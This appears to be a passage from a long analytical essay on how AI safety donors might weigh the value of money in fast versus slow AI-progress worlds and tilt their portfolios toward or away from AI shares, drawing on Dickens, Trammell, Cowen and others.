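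The note's view that later AI is safer is open to doubt. Today's AI systems learn first from human writing, which may make them easier to train to act on human values than systems that learned only by winning games. The note calls this the most convincing argument against its view, because AI that arrives soon will probably use today's methods. If the argument is right, the chances of avoiding takeover differ less between early and late AI, and so does the value of money spent on what comes after.

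### What spending schedules imply

Models of how fast to spend seem to be another source of estimates, since they also weigh early AI against late AI. In Dickens's model, donors decide once a decade how much of their money to spend on safety research, and enough research must be done before AI arrives at an uncertain date. If the median arrival date is 2050, the optimal spending rate peaks at about 3% of the money a year. If the median is ten years away, the optimal rate is about 5% a year in the first decade and 1% to 2% after that if AI has still not arrived. If the median is a century away, the optimal rate is zero for the first fifty years.

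Shorter timelines call for faster spending, but that doesn't mean R is above 1. Suppose a dollar saved today grows by a factor G before the next spending date, and there is a probability p that AI arrives first. On the best schedule, a dollar spent now does as much expected good as a dollar saved, so

value of a dollar now = G × (1 − p) × value of a dollar later, if AI has not arrived

With G = 1.5 and p = 0.3, a dollar saved for later does about 5% less good than one spent today. If AI arrives first, the saved dollar buys no safety research, so the model sets R to zero for money a fund still holds when AI arrives by surprise. A fund can respond to that possible loss by spending at a high rate.

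*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* includes an exception, a "fire alarm" that sounds shortly before AI arrives. A donor who hears it knows the arrival date and spends all remaining money before then. Saved money therefore has some value in the fast-progress world, and R depends on how long the warning lasts and how much work a donor can buy in that time. The model also separates research from influence over AI developers and accounts for the level of competition for that influence.

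An extension of that model estimates how planning for the wrong timeline affects donors' chance of success, discounting successes that come later. It uses a short timeline with a median of 2027 and a longer one with a median of 2039. In an example of medium difficulty, if the short timeline is true, donors who planned for it have a discounted chance of success of 21.3%, compared with 17.8% for those who planned for the longer one. If the longer timeline is true, donors who planned for it have 17.2%, compared with 12.7% for those who planned for the short one. Planning for the wrong timeline therefore loses 16% of the attainable success if AI comes early and 26% if it comes late.

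Donors in the second group have spent heavily in the early years and have little left for the rest of a long wait. That loss suggests that money would be worth having in the slow-progress world, but it is not an estimate of R, because it combines the effect of having less money with the effect of spending it at the wrong time, and averages over many arrival dates.

The 2026 dispute over saving money has the same limitation, since Manifund and MacAskill give figures for the share of a budget to spend by the end of 2029, not for the value of a dollar in either world. *we need unhobbled donors* argues that the discount rate on spending is extremely high because a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot. Its examples include the 2026 midterm elections and the chance to shape what candidates run on in 2028. These opportunities close on the same dates whether AI is fast or slow,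 so they are reasons to give early but leave R roughly unchanged for the remaining money.

### Have donors already evened out the difference?

Vasco Grilo, who has offered public bets against short AI timelines, made an argument that might seem to settle R without any estimates. He reasoned that donors have an incentive to make the last dollar equally effective in every year. If Open Philanthropy thought its least effective grants in 2025 would do more good than those in 2029, it should have moved money from 2029 to 2025 until the difference disappeared. Grilo therefore assumed that the cost-effectiveness of donations varies little over time.

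One reply was that Open Philanthropy seemed to have too few staff to make all the good grants available, especially in technical AI safety, so outside donors might still find better opportunities early. Grilo answered that the same reasoning applies to spending on staff, and that anyone who expects the value of Open Philanthropy's grants to fall is implying that it has made a mistake. This is fair for a long-run plan, but hiring and training grantmakers takes time, and a funder can be short of them for years without having planned badly.

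Investment returns weaken the argument even if its premises are right. If money grows at 8% a year, $1 saved in 2025 becomes $1.36 in 2029, so a donor should be indifferent between the two dates when each dollar in 2029 does about 26% less good than one in 2025. At the returns of 10 to 100 times discussed on Forethought's podcast, that figure would be 90% to 99%.

The argument also concerns dates, while R concerns possible worlds. A donor can move money from 2029 to 2025 by spending it early. But changing when money is spent can't move it from a slow-progress 2029 to a fast-progress 2029, because only one of them will happen and the donor must choose before knowing which. Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good today and, in 2029, will do 0.5 units if progress is fast and 1.5 if progress is slow, with equal probability. The average in 2029 is 1 unit, so, leaving returns aside, the donor has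 no reason to change the schedule. But R is 0.33, and no amount of saving or early spending will remove the difference between the two worlds.

To even out the value of a safety dollar across the two worlds, donors would need assets that pay more in one than in the other. If large donors traded such assets freely, at fair prices and for the sake of their missions, they would push R towards 1. The largest donors have had little chance to do this because so much of their wealth is still tied up in AI shares. Grilo's argument gives reason to doubt large, predictable differences between years, but not a value of R far from 1.

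### The estimates side by side

The high estimates mostly omit the factors behind the low ones, and vice versa. Vollmer's estimate of 10 dates from 2021, before AI shares had become the main source of new safety money. Suppose it accounts for everything except that change and the worth of the future. If allied donors can spend eight times as much in the fast-progress world and γ is 1, the estimate falls to 1.25. Adjusting for the worth of the future with Taylor's and MacAskill's ratios for 2027 and 2035 lowers it to between 0.8 and 1. With only twice as much allied money, R would be between 3 and 4. R therefore depends more on other donors' spending than on anything in Forethought's table, and nobody has published separate forecasts of that spending for fast and slow worlds.

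In the table, R is the value of a dollar in the earlier or faster world divided by its value in the later or slower one. If an estimate covers only part of R, it has to be multiplied by D or another unknown to get R.

| Estimate | Worlds compared | Implied R | Basis | Side of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt, 2015 | AI within 20 years; in 20 to 70 years | About 10 (1.4 to 30) | Five researchers' guesses, put into a formula | Above |
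| Vollmer, 2021 | Short and long timelines, undated | 10 | Guess | Above |
| Dickens, 2021 | The same | 100 | Guess, offered as plausible | Above |
| Dickens, 2022, from volatility | Progress one standard deviation fast or slow over ten years | 1.3 to 3.5 | Assumed formula with measured inputs | Above, by assumption |
| Dickens, 2022, from forecasts | AI one standard deviation early or late | 7 to 14 | Assumed formula with forecasts from 2017 and 2022 | Above, by assumption |
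| Dickens, 2022, compound-until-AGI | Any early and late arrival | 1 | Assumed formula | Exactly 1, by assumption |
| Forethought, 2026, preventing takeover | 2027; 2035 | 0.64 to 0.77, times D | Guesses about the worth of the future | Could be either; authors lean below for funders |
| Forethought, 2026, preventing takeover | 2035; 2045 | 1.6 to 1.8, times D | The same | Could be either; authors lean above |
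| Forethought, 2026, improving the future | Earlier and later AI | No number | Judgement | Authors lean below |
| Manifund, 2026 | AI shares up tenfold; flat | 0.1, times the other three factors | Invented example of rival donors' wealth | Could be either |
| Grilo | Different years, not different worlds | 1, if it applied to worlds | Argument from donors' incentives | Does not determine R |

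## From a value ratio to a portfolio

Once a fund has chosen values for R and γ, it can calculate how much money it should want in each world, and therefore how much of an AI asset to hold.

### The two-world rule

Suppose a fund agrees with the market's odds of fast progress, q. Ignoring interest, a claim that pays $1 only if progress is fast costs q dollars today, and one that pays $1 only if progress is slow costs 1 − q. If q is 20%, the claims cost 20 cents and 80 cents, so the fund can give up $1 if progress is slow in exchange for $4 if it is fast. Slow progress is four times as likely, so the trade leaves the fund's expected money unchanged.

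The fund should keep trading until a dollar of today's money does the same expected good in either world. That dollar buys 1/q dollars in the fast-progress world, which arrive with probability q, so the odds cancel out. The same happens in the slow-progress world. What remains is the value of the next dollar, which is R × W_fast^(−γ) in the fast-progress world and W_slow^(−γ) in the slow one, if we measure both in units of slow-world impact. Setting them equal gives

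W_fast / W_slow = R^(1/γ)

If R is 1/3 and γ is 1, the fund should have a third as much money in the fast-progress world as in the slow one. If γ is 2, it should have 58% as much.

Suppose an AI asset costs $1 and pays $3 in the fast-progress world and $0.50 in the slow one. If the fast-progress world has a 20% chance, the asset pays $1 on average, the same as a safe asset that pays $1 in both worlds. For each dollar it starts with, a fund that puts a share h in the AI asset and the rest in the safe one ends up with 1 + 2h dollars in the fast-progress world and 1 − 0.5h in the slow one. With x = R^(1/γ), the rule gives h = (x − 1)/(2 + 0.5x). The table applies this to a fund of $100 million.

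| R | AI holding, γ = 1 | Money, fast / slow ($ million) | AI holding, γ = 2 | Money, fast / slow ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 129% | 357 / 36 | 60% | 221 / 70 |
| 3 | 57% | 214 / 71 | 26% | 151 / 87 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 | 100 / 100 |
| 1/3 | −31% | 38 / 115 | −18% | 63 / 109 |
| 1/10 | −44% | 12 / 122 | −32% | 37 / 116 |

A holding above 100% requires borrowing, and a negative holding means shorting the AI asset. The negative holdings are smaller because each dollar of the asset sold short loses $2 in the fast-progress world, so a short position of 50% would lose the entire fund in that world.

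The slow tilt is also worth less than the fast one. At R = 1/3 and γ = 1, the fund gives up $62 million in the fast-progress world to gain $15 million in the slow one, which does as much good as having 6% more money in both. The fast tilt at R = 3 is worth 14% more money. The slow tilt is worth less because a fund can't gain much by betting on an outcome the market already prices as 80% likely. If the odds were even, it would be worth 14% too.

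### Holding less AI before shorting it

In the table, a fund with R = 1 holds no AI asset because the asset earns no more on average than the safe one. Real shares normally offer a premium for their risk, so an ordinary fund holds some of everything, including AI, and has more money in the fast-progress world even if it has no view about R. The rule still works if the fund starts with the ratio of fast-world to slow-world money that it would choose on financial grounds alone and multiplies it by R^(1/γ).

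An ordinary fund now has a large share of its money in AI. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 AI-related companies that made up 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The list is broad, since it includes eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment as well as 29 companies more directly involved in AI.

Suppose an index fund has 49% of its money in the AI asset from the example and the rest in something that pays the same in both worlds. With γ = 1, a value ratio of 1/2 would cut the AI holding to 12%. A ratio of 1/3 would cut it to −5%, so the fund would sell all its AI shares and short a small amount. With γ = 2, the same ratios would cut the holding to 29% and 19%. So for most moderate values of R below 1, a slow tilt mainly means owning less AI than the index does. Selling shares the fund owns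 is also easier than shorting, because the fund pays no borrowing fee and can't lose more than it has if the shares rise.

Donors with most of their wealth in one AI company have more rebalancing to do, and some have passed up chances to start. According to *Most donors get risk wrong*, Anthropic staff could sell some of their shares in April, but so many kept them that buyers could not get as many as they wanted. Keeping the shares has paid off so far, but most individual shares have done badly over the long run. The same post cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 American shares since 1926, which found that most returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills.

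### A small fund in a large field

The γ in the rule measures how fast the fund's own spending lowers the value of its next dollar. If γ is 1 for the field as a whole, it is only about 0.01 for a fund with 1% of the field's money, so the rule raises R to the power of 100. A fund following the rule would then have almost no money in the fast-progress world even if R were 0.9, and almost none in the slow one if R were 1.1.

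Phil Trammell's *Against much financial risk tolerance* (2023) explains where this kind of reasoning goes wrong. Imagine a billionaire who divides $1 billion among 1,000 managers and wants 60% of it in shares and 40% in bonds. If 999 managers follow that plan, the last one should too. The small size of that manager's $1 million share doesn't justify taking extra risk, because all the managers gain and lose together. Trammell concludes that a small donor should decide what the field's combined portfolio ought to look like, then invest to move it in that direction.

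For a safety fund, R therefore has to reflect what other donors own. If they already hold the right combined portfolio, R is 1 and a small fund has no reason to tilt. If they don't, the small fund should take an extreme position, because it can't correct the imbalance alone. Take the earlier example in which a dollar would do four times as much good in the fast-progress world if funding were equal, but allied donors have eight times as much money there. With γ at 1, the field should have only four times as much money in the fast-progress world, so it has too much in AI. A new fund that held only safe assets would bring the funding ratio down to four only if it were a third larger than the other donors' combined funds in the slow-progress world. Any smaller fund should hold no AI shares and might even short them.

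However, many small funds could make the same calculation and together buy too much of the same assets. Paul Christiano's *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* (2013) argues that altruists can concentrate on assets that pay off where their money does the most good with little downside, since they do not need to diversify as individuals. This advantage shrinks as others in the cause copy them. For example, vegetarian campaigns might normally have less use for money if McDonald's failed, but not if all their donors had owned McDonald's shares and gone broke too.

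Harris and Dickens weighed these points in *When to diversify?*, which also contains their estimates of mission-correlated returns. They accepted that small donors could in theory be orders of magnitude less risk-averse than large ones, but expected them to be only somewhat less so in practice, because small accounts limit risk, the models may be wrong, and donors should ask what would happen if everyone did the same. The AI safety funder in their estimates might plausibly put 20% of a portfolio into AI shares.

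Estimates of γ for a whole field vary widely. For global health charities, Trammell cites an estimate of 0.375 from Berger and Favaloro of Open Philanthropy, and one from Dickens of at least 1 and perhaps more than 3. In the two-world example with R at 1/3, a γ of 0.375 gives an AI holding of −47%, while a γ of 3 gives −13%. Trammell thinks the low estimate doesn't account for how other funding tends to rise and fall with markets. A commenter from Open Philanthropy replied that much of this funding, such as foreign aid, hardly follows markets from year to year, and that returns diminish more slowly when a funder can spread money over many kinds of work.

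### When progress can take any speed

Two scenarios are too few to describe a real asset. As Harris and Dickens pointed out, a two-scenario model can't in general match the averages, volatilities and correlations of all its variables at once. The AI asset in the example also follows AI progress perfectly, which no real share does.

Dickens built a model in which progress and asset prices can take any value and both follow lognormal distributions. Suppose impact per dollar is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power k. If k is 1, doubling the speed doubles impact per dollar, and if k is −1, it halves it. The fund can hold AI shares and short an equal value of other shares, so that the position doesn't move with the rest of its portfolio and, at fair prices, has an expected return of zero. The best size for this position is

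tilt = k × correlation × volatility of AI progress ÷ (γ × volatility of the asset)

The formula balances the position's return against its risk. Each dollar in the position earns Harris's mission-correlated return, calculated here with k × volatility of AI progress in place of the volatility of relative impact per dollar. The risk is equivalent to a loss of γ/2 × (tilt × volatility of the asset)² a year. That loss grows with the square of the tilt, so beyond some point another dollar adds more to the loss than to the return.

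With a correlation of 0.3, volatilities of 15% for AI progress and 25% for the shares, and γ at 1.5, the tilt is 0.3 × 0.15 ÷ (1.5 × 0.25), or 12% of the fund. This assumes k = 1, Dickens's main assumption. If k = −1, the tilt is −12%. Either way, it is worth only about 0.07% a year, or about $70,000 on a fund of $100 million.

The tilt is small partly because k = 1 implies a modest R. Repeating the earlier volatility calculation with 15% a year over ten years gives an R of e^(0.95), or about 2.6, between worlds one standard deviation above and below the average. If k is −1, R is about 0.39. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* contrasts this with a bakery that has a 10% profit margin and whose only cost is wheat. A 5% rise in the price of wheat wipes out almost half the bakery's profit, so it has a strong reason to hedge. If AI progress is 5% faster than expected,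 the value of a safety dollar rises by only about 5%.

A fund that has estimated R can find k by dividing the natural logarithm of R by 0.95. An R of 1/3 gives a k of −1.2 and a tilt of −14%, and an R of 1/10 gives a k of −2.4 and a tilt of −29%. When a fund estimates R directly, the volatility of AI progress cancels out of the formula. The fund then needs to know only how different the two worlds are for its mission, how well the asset separates them, and how much risk it can bear.

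The threshold model of alignment research gives another way to choose k. Suppose the research completed before AI arrives is inversely proportional to the speed of progress, and the log of the research required has a standard deviation of 1. Then k is 1 + ln z, where z is the research the field expects to complete as a share of the median requirement. Dickens's value of 1 is right if the field expects to reach the median, which gives it an even chance of success. If it expects to reach 37% of the median, k is 0 and the fund shouldn't tilt. At 5%, k is −2 and the tilt is −24%.

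### The inputs that matter most

The table starts from a tilt of −12% and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Resulting tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| k, the effect of speed on impact per dollar | −1 | −2 to 2 | −24% to +24% |
| Correlation of AI shares with AI progress | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −4% to −20% |
| Volatility of AI progress | 15% | 4% to 20% | −3% to −16% |
| γ | 1.5 | 1 to 3 | −18% to −6% |
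| Volatility of AI shares | 25% | 20% to 40% | −15% to −8% |

Only k changes the direction of the tilt within these ranges. Better measurements of the other inputs could keep a fund from taking a tilt three times too large, but they would not help a fund that had the wrong sign for k. Average progress doesn't appear in the formula, so the tilt is only a position on progress being faster or slower than expected.

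A fund that tilts by −12% loses the equivalent of about 0.2% a year if k turns out to be 1, three times what it would have gained if k were −1. So it should be more than 75% confident about the sign of k before making the full tilt. A less confident fund can use its average estimate of k. If it gives a 70% chance to k = −1 and a 30% chance to k = 1, the average is −0.4 and the tilt is about −5%.

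### What Dickens found

Dickens first applied the general model to causes of any kind, always with k = 1. The ordinary portfolio had an expected return of 8% a year and the hedge had an expected return of zero, both with a volatility of 18%. The hedge's share of the combined position ranged from 1.7% to 29%. It was 1.7% with a correlation of 0.25 and a mission target with a volatility of 3%, roughly that of carbon dioxide emissions. It was 29% with a correlation of 0.9 and a target volatility of 20%.

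After looking at data on AI, Dickens considered a correlation of 0.9 too optimistic and took 0.5 as an upper bound. At a volatility of 20%, a correlation of 0.5 gives the hedge an 18% share, and 0.25 gives it 10%. These are shares of a portfolio that relies heavily on borrowing. At γ = 1.5, the 29% share is a hedge worth 67% of the fund, alongside ordinary investments worth 165%.

In the 2022 essay on AI, Dickens asks the narrower question of what donors should do with the next dollar they can move. These donors have half their money in a few concentrated "legacy" holdings, half in a well-diversified portfolio, and none in a hedge. They sell a little of the legacy holdings and buy either more of the diversified portfolio or a basket of AI shares. Dickens compares these two purchases at a volatility of 30%, reached by borrowing at 2% interest.

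The comparison depends on what the diversified portfolio contains. A mix of the world's shares and bonds would return about 12% a year at that volatility. A factor portfolio, which is weighted towards cheap shares and shares that have recently risen, would return about 19%. The AI basket was expected to return 7% at its normal volatility of 25%, or about 8% at 30%. It lost to the factor portfolio even on optimistic assumptions about correlation and volatility, but beat the world mix if its correlation with AI progress was high enough.

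The essay gives γ as 1.5 in its list of inputs but as 2 in an appendix, where Dickens explains choosing 2 to be generous to mission hedging. Each value can be checked against the results. The AI basket returns 4 points less than the world mix but adds less to risks the donors already bear. At γ = 2, that difference in risk is worth 2.7 points, so the basket's mission-correlated return has to supply the other 1.3. At γ = 1.5, it has to supply 2.0. The table compares the correlations these figures imply with the published ones.

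| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation at which the AI basket won in the essay | Approximate threshold, γ = 2 | Approximate threshold, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 (but not 0.2) | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 15% | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Below 10% | No plausible value | Above 0.43 | Above 0.66 |

The published results fit a γ of 2. With 1.5, hedging would have looked considerably worse.

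Dickens gave a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not mission hedge with their next dollar, and a 60% chance that they should not hold extra AI shares for any reason, including a belief that the market underrates AI. Dickens also gave a 75% chance that k = 1 overstates the value of hedging, and an 85% chance that any hedge with a correlation above 0.5 would have an expected loss. None of these is the probability that money does more good when progress is slow. For example, if the true k were 0.5, k = 1 would overstate the value of hedging, but the true value would still favour AI shares.

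When Dickens instead looked for the best overall portfolio, assuming free, unlimited borrowing, the hedge was 5% to 24% of the fund, alongside a diversified portfolio of 296% to 538%. With total investments capped at twice the size of the fund, the hedge fell to zero even with the most favourable inputs. Dickens warned against treating the first set of figures as realistic.

### Whether the same objection applies to leveraging

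Dickens argues against hedging because of its opportunity cost. Most donors borrow and diversify too little, so a dollar spent on AI shares could have done more in a better ordinary portfolio. This objection doesn't apply to much of a slow tilt, because a donor who sells AI shares and buys a diversified portfolio is making the trade Dickens recommends. The legacy holdings in the essay have a correlation of 0.2 with AI progress. If k is −1, each dollar moved out of them also avoids a mission cost of about 0.9% a year. But those donors should diversify even if R is 1, so selling is not evidence that they are mission leveraging.

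The objection applies again once the donors have diversified and want to go further. Money they put into a slow-AI asset can't also buy more of the diversified portfolio, so a low expected return counts against the asset just as it would against a hedge. But a slow-AI asset has one advantage over AI shares, because the AI basket has a correlation of 0.7 with the legacy holdings and so adds to a risk the donors already have. At γ = 2 and a volatility of 30%, that added risk is equivalent to losing almost 12 points of return a year on each dollar invested. An equally volatile asset unrelated to the donors' holdings would carry almost no such penalty for the first dollar, so it could be worth buying at a much lower expected return.

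The borrowed portfolio is also less attractive than its 12% return suggests. For an investor who can borrow, the standard formula for the best volatility is the portfolio's return above the cost of borrowing, divided by its volatility and then by γ. For the world mix at γ = 2, that is (5% − 2%) ÷ 9% ÷ 2, or about 17%, far below the 30% in the essay. At 17% volatility, the portfolio would return between 7% and 8%. Dickens calculated that a well-diversified portfolio run at 30% volatility would have lost about 85% of its value in the Great Depression and 70% in 2008. A safety fund that has to pay salaries every year might not be able to keep supporting its grantees after a loss of that size.

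For funds that can't borrow, the world mix returns 5% and AI shares return 7%, so Dickens thought these funds should probably mission hedge with their next dollar. (Under the general model, most of them should not, because its hedge has an expected return of zero.) The same gap in returns weakens the case for mission leveraging. If k is −1, a fund that moves a dollar from AI shares into the world mix gives up two points of expected return to avoid a mission cost of about 1.1 points, and only the reduction in risk can make up the difference.

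But much of the world mix is bonds, and a fund that sells AI shares doesn't have to buy bonds. Dickens expected AI shares to return about the same as the stock market, so a fund that replaces them with shares in companies outside AI should expect to lose little or no return, and it doesn't need to borrow. Such companies still make up half of the S&P 500, and Bianco found that their correlation with the AI half over six-month periods had recently turned slightly negative.

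## Disagreeing with the market about timelines is a separate reason to trade

The tilts calculated so far assume that the fund accepts the market's odds of fast progress. Some AI safety donors hold AI shares because they expect faster AI progress than other investors do.

A commenter on *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* pointed out that people often conflate two claims. The first, which Dickens's essay examines, is that money matters more in worlds where AI advances quickly. The second is that people in effective altruism know a "secret", which is that everyone else underestimates AI progress. Dickens agreed, edited the introduction to say so, and added that testing the second claim would take an entirely different approach.

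Dickens had thought about that question but made little progress. Growth companies, whose share prices depend on expected expansion, have lagged the market as a group, although the very best performers are almost always growth companies. An investor with a correct timeline still has to own the companies that succeed, and those companies have to capture the benefits instead of passing them on to the whole economy. Progress also has to be gradual enough for the investor to spend the gains. Dickens guessed at a 35% chance that progress would be gradual and would leave time to spend most of the money. By a rough estimate in private notes, that justified putting only about one extra percentage point of the portfolio in a very large technology company.

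### Adding the fund's own odds

Let p be the fund's own probability of a fast-progress world. A dollar of today's money still buys 1/q dollars in that world, but the fund now expects them to arrive with probability p, so the probabilities no longer cancel. The two-world rule becomes

W_fast / W_slow = [R × (own odds ÷ market odds)]^(1/γ)

Odds here are the probability of fast progress divided by the probability of slow progress, so a 20% probability of fast progress means odds of 1/4. If the fund agrees with the market, the belief term (the fund's odds ÷ the market's odds) is 1 and has no effect.

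Suppose a short-timelines fund gives fast progress a 50% chance when the market price implies 20%, and thinks R is 1/3. Its odds are 1 and the market's are 1/4, so the belief term is 4 and the whole bracket is 4/3. With γ at 1, the fund should have a third more money in the fast-progress world than in the slow one, even though it thinks a dollar does three times as much good in the slow one. To achieve this with the AI asset from the earlier example, which costs $1 and pays $3 or $0.50, it should invest 12.5% of its money in that asset. If R were below 1/4, the fund should have more money in the slow-progress world instead.

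A profit-seeking investor with the same beliefs and the same γ would hold 75%. The mission therefore reduces the position by five-sixths, and a fund that looked only at its final holding could easily miss how much R had reduced it.

A long-timelines fund might give fast progress only a 10% chance and think R is 3. Its odds are then 1/9, the belief term is 4/9, and the bracket is again 4/3. This fund should also hold 12.5% in AI, although an investor with the same beliefs who cared only about profit would short AI with 25% of their money. The fund's break-even R is 2.25.

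The two funds own the same portfolio for opposite reasons, so they should react differently when prices move, and each needs a record of why it bought its AI shares to know when to sell them. Suppose other investors adopt the short-timelines fund's view and the market odds rise to 50%. The fund no longer expects an unusual profit from AI, so its position should depend only on its value ratio, and it should sell its holding and short AI with 70% of its money. If the market odds fall to 10% instead, the long-timelines fund should raise its holding to 50%.

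### Where the two reasons get mixed up

Donors who buy AI shares because they expect AI sooner than the market does are making a bet, even if they call it a hedge. For the short-timelines fund above, the shares pay off in scenarios where money does less good, so the position is worthwhile only because the fund expects to profit from it. One test is whether the fund would keep the shares if it came to agree with the market's odds.

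Mission-correlated investing can be worthwhile even if prices are fair. The earlier fund with R at 1/3 accepted the market's odds and still gained the equivalent of 6% more money by shorting AI. Fair prices make this kind of trade cheap because the fund pays no premium to move money from one outcome to another.

Optimism about the pace of AI doesn't settle the matter either, because Dickens's formula for the tilt leaves out average progress. The benchmark data in Dickens's essay are a good illustration. Average yearly improvement on AI tests was 10.7% over 1985 to 2019 and 40.6% over 2015 to 2019, while the standard deviation was 15.4% in the longer period and 15.7% in the shorter one. The formula would give almost the same tilt in both cases. (Dickens did add that someone who expects progress to keep accelerating should be more uncertain about it, and greater uncertainty does raise the tilt.)

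A fund also can't infer R from its own timeline. R compares how much good a dollar would do in each world if that world came about, so a fund that is nearly sure AI will arrive by 2028 can't conclude from that alone that a dollar would do more good in that world. Suppose a fund gives fast progress a 90% chance and thinks R is 0.1. If it has the same amount of money in both worlds, slightly more than half of the expected good from its next dollar still comes from the slow-progress world, because 0.1 × 1 is more than 0.9 × 0.1.

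### Market odds are not the same as beliefs

The belief term compares the fund's forecast with a price, which reflects both how likely investors think each world is and how much they want money in it. If they expect to be poor in the fast-progress world, they will pay extra for assets that do well there, and q will be higher than the probability they assign to that world.

*Hedging the Singularity*, by the Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen (2026), models this case. A sudden jump in AI productivity displaces the typical investor's labour income and cuts their consumption by a quarter. Listed AI shares are their only protection, and only a partial one, because they can't buy founders' stakes or shares in companies that don't exist yet. With γ at 4, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to them after the jump (0.75^(−4)), so investors who all believed in a 1% yearly chance of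 a jump would price claims on it as if the chance were about 3%. In the model, AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other shares at 13.3 times. The size of the premium is only suggestive, because the model's inputs are assumptions and AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline.

The premium can also push q below the probability investors believe. If the typical investor would be 50% richer in the fast-progress world and γ is 2, an extra dollar there is worth only 44% as much to them as it would be otherwise, and investors who all believed in a 20% chance of fast progress would set q at 10%. If a fund also believed in 20%, its odds would be 2.25 times the market's. Other investors would agree with its forecast and be paying it to bear a risk they disliked, but the fund might think it had noticed something they had missed. Buying more AI could still be right for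 that fund, but only to earn the ordinary reward for risk, and its forecasting record would be irrelevant to that decision.

Even the direction in which AI news moves prices can be unclear. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 model releases. Long-term US government bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around releases of models whose weights anyone could download. Forecasts of AGI moved similarly around both.

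### Should people who fear AI short the market?

The economist Tyler Cowen has argued for several years that people who expect a catastrophe from AI should trade on that belief. In a column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2023), Cowen wrote that market prices do not reflect the risk of doom, and that anyone who believes in it could probably profit during "some intermediate period" by shorting the market and buying assets that gain from volatility. Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) lists ten replies that Cowen had heard and considered "first-order wrong", including that nobody knows when the world will end and that money is useless if it does. Cowen advised continually buying puts with a small percentage of one's wealth. A put is an option to sell at a set price, so it gains value when the market falls, and the buyer can't lose more than they paid for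 it.

The argument only works if prices fall before the catastrophe itself, when people recognise that it might be coming and investors still have time to sell their puts.

Tom Chivers, who takes AI risk seriously, objected in 2026 that his median expectation was for AI to boost the economy enormously, so a short position would probably lose money, and that if AI instead killed everyone, the position would be pointless. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that one could stay invested in shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only after a large fall. Cowen thought most bad scenarios have moments of great worry when the owner could cash in. Cowen also considered long positions weak evidence of sincerity, because they earn a normal return for their risk even if the beliefs behind them are completely wrong.

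That last point is a fair test of sincerity, but it doesn't help a fund choose its assets. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) observed that safety advocates had mostly given him bullish investment advice, which was to buy Nvidia or options that pay if the stock market rises fast. They expect rapid progress and see a risk of extinction, and the rapid progress matters more to an investor. Yglesias wrote that the opposite of their view, in market terms, is that AI is all a bubble.

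A donor who thinks fast AI progress is more likely than the market does can have reason to bet on it, even if they think it could end in catastrophe. Suppose a donor gives fast progress a 50% probability, while market prices imply 20%. The donor expects 40% of fast-progress worlds to end in catastrophe before any gains can be spent, and otherwise values money equally in both worlds. R, the value of money in the fast-progress world relative to the other, is then 0.6. The belief term, which is the donor's odds of fast progress divided by the market's, is 4. Their product is 2.4, so the donor should want 2.4 times as much money in the fast-progress world and should be long assets that pay off there, despite believing there is a 20% chance of catastrophe.

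A different reply is that there will be no intermediate period. One forum commenter argued that most people won't believe the world is ending even when it is, so there will be no panic selling from which investors who saw it coming could profit. Another commenter thought that much of the danger lies in worlds where AI is extremely profitable and the profits drive a reckless race, which would keep share prices high until very late.

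Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reproduces a formal model from a post on the blog Model Thinking, originally titled "The end times portfolio is long". An investor divides their money between a safe bond, AI shares and other shares, and discounts the future more heavily the more likely they think doom is. The discounting doesn't affect the best mix of assets, so pessimists should spend their money sooner but hold the same portfolio while they have it. This result follows from the assumption that average returns and volatility stay constant over time. Cowen disagrees with that assumption, because people who expect a crash on the way to catastrophe should expect much worse returns.

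These positions rest on different assumptions about when money is useful. Cowen's puts pay during a scare, so the owner needs time to use the money before the catastrophe. A donor who keeps holding shares has to sell them and spend the money during the boom, and gets nothing from shares held too long. Chivers assumes that in the worst case there is no time to use money after prices fall. A private investor may be satisfied with a few good years of consumption, but a safety fund needs enough time for its grants to change the outcome, which is a stricter condition for both strategies.

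At fair prices, buying a put gives up a little money in every scenario in exchange for a payout in scenarios where the market has crashed. If only half of those crashes leave the fund time to spend the proceeds well, a dollar in those usable crashes has to do more than twice as much good as an average dollar for the puts to be worth buying for the mission. That could be true, because the public would be alarmed and allied donors with AI shares would have lost much of their money. But puts usually cost more than they pay back on average, so the dollar would have to do even more good, and puts cost more when many people are afraid. In February 2026, FXStreet (2026) described traders crowding into puts while options that pay off when the market rises were cheap.

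Cowen's argument is separate from the case for mission leveraging, though both might lead a fund to buy the same puts. Cowen has in mind a world where AI is powerful and frightening, while mission leveraging is aimed at one where AI falls short of expectations. A put on an AI-heavy index pays in both worlds, but a dollar may do very different amounts of good in each, so the fund would be wrong to count both payoffs towards a slow tilt.

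### How far to trust a private timeline

*AGI and the EMH* makes the case for deferring to the market. The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) is the theory that prices already reflect the information available to investors. If it is a sensible starting point, interest rates too low for imminent transformative AI are a reason to doubt short timelines as well as a possible chance to profit.

Forecasters find it hard to beat a market price even when they can see it. ForecastBench is a public test that asks people and AI systems to predict future events, including some that people are already betting on. Dominus (2026) found that 442 of its 527 forecasters had done worse on those market questions than the price they were given. After correcting for the number of forecasters tested, none had reliably beaten the price, though one AI system and the median of the superforecasters (people with a proven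 record of accurate predictions) came close. The questions are mostly about other subjects and resolve fairly soon, so the result is better evidence about forecasters' habits than about whether AI shares are cheap.

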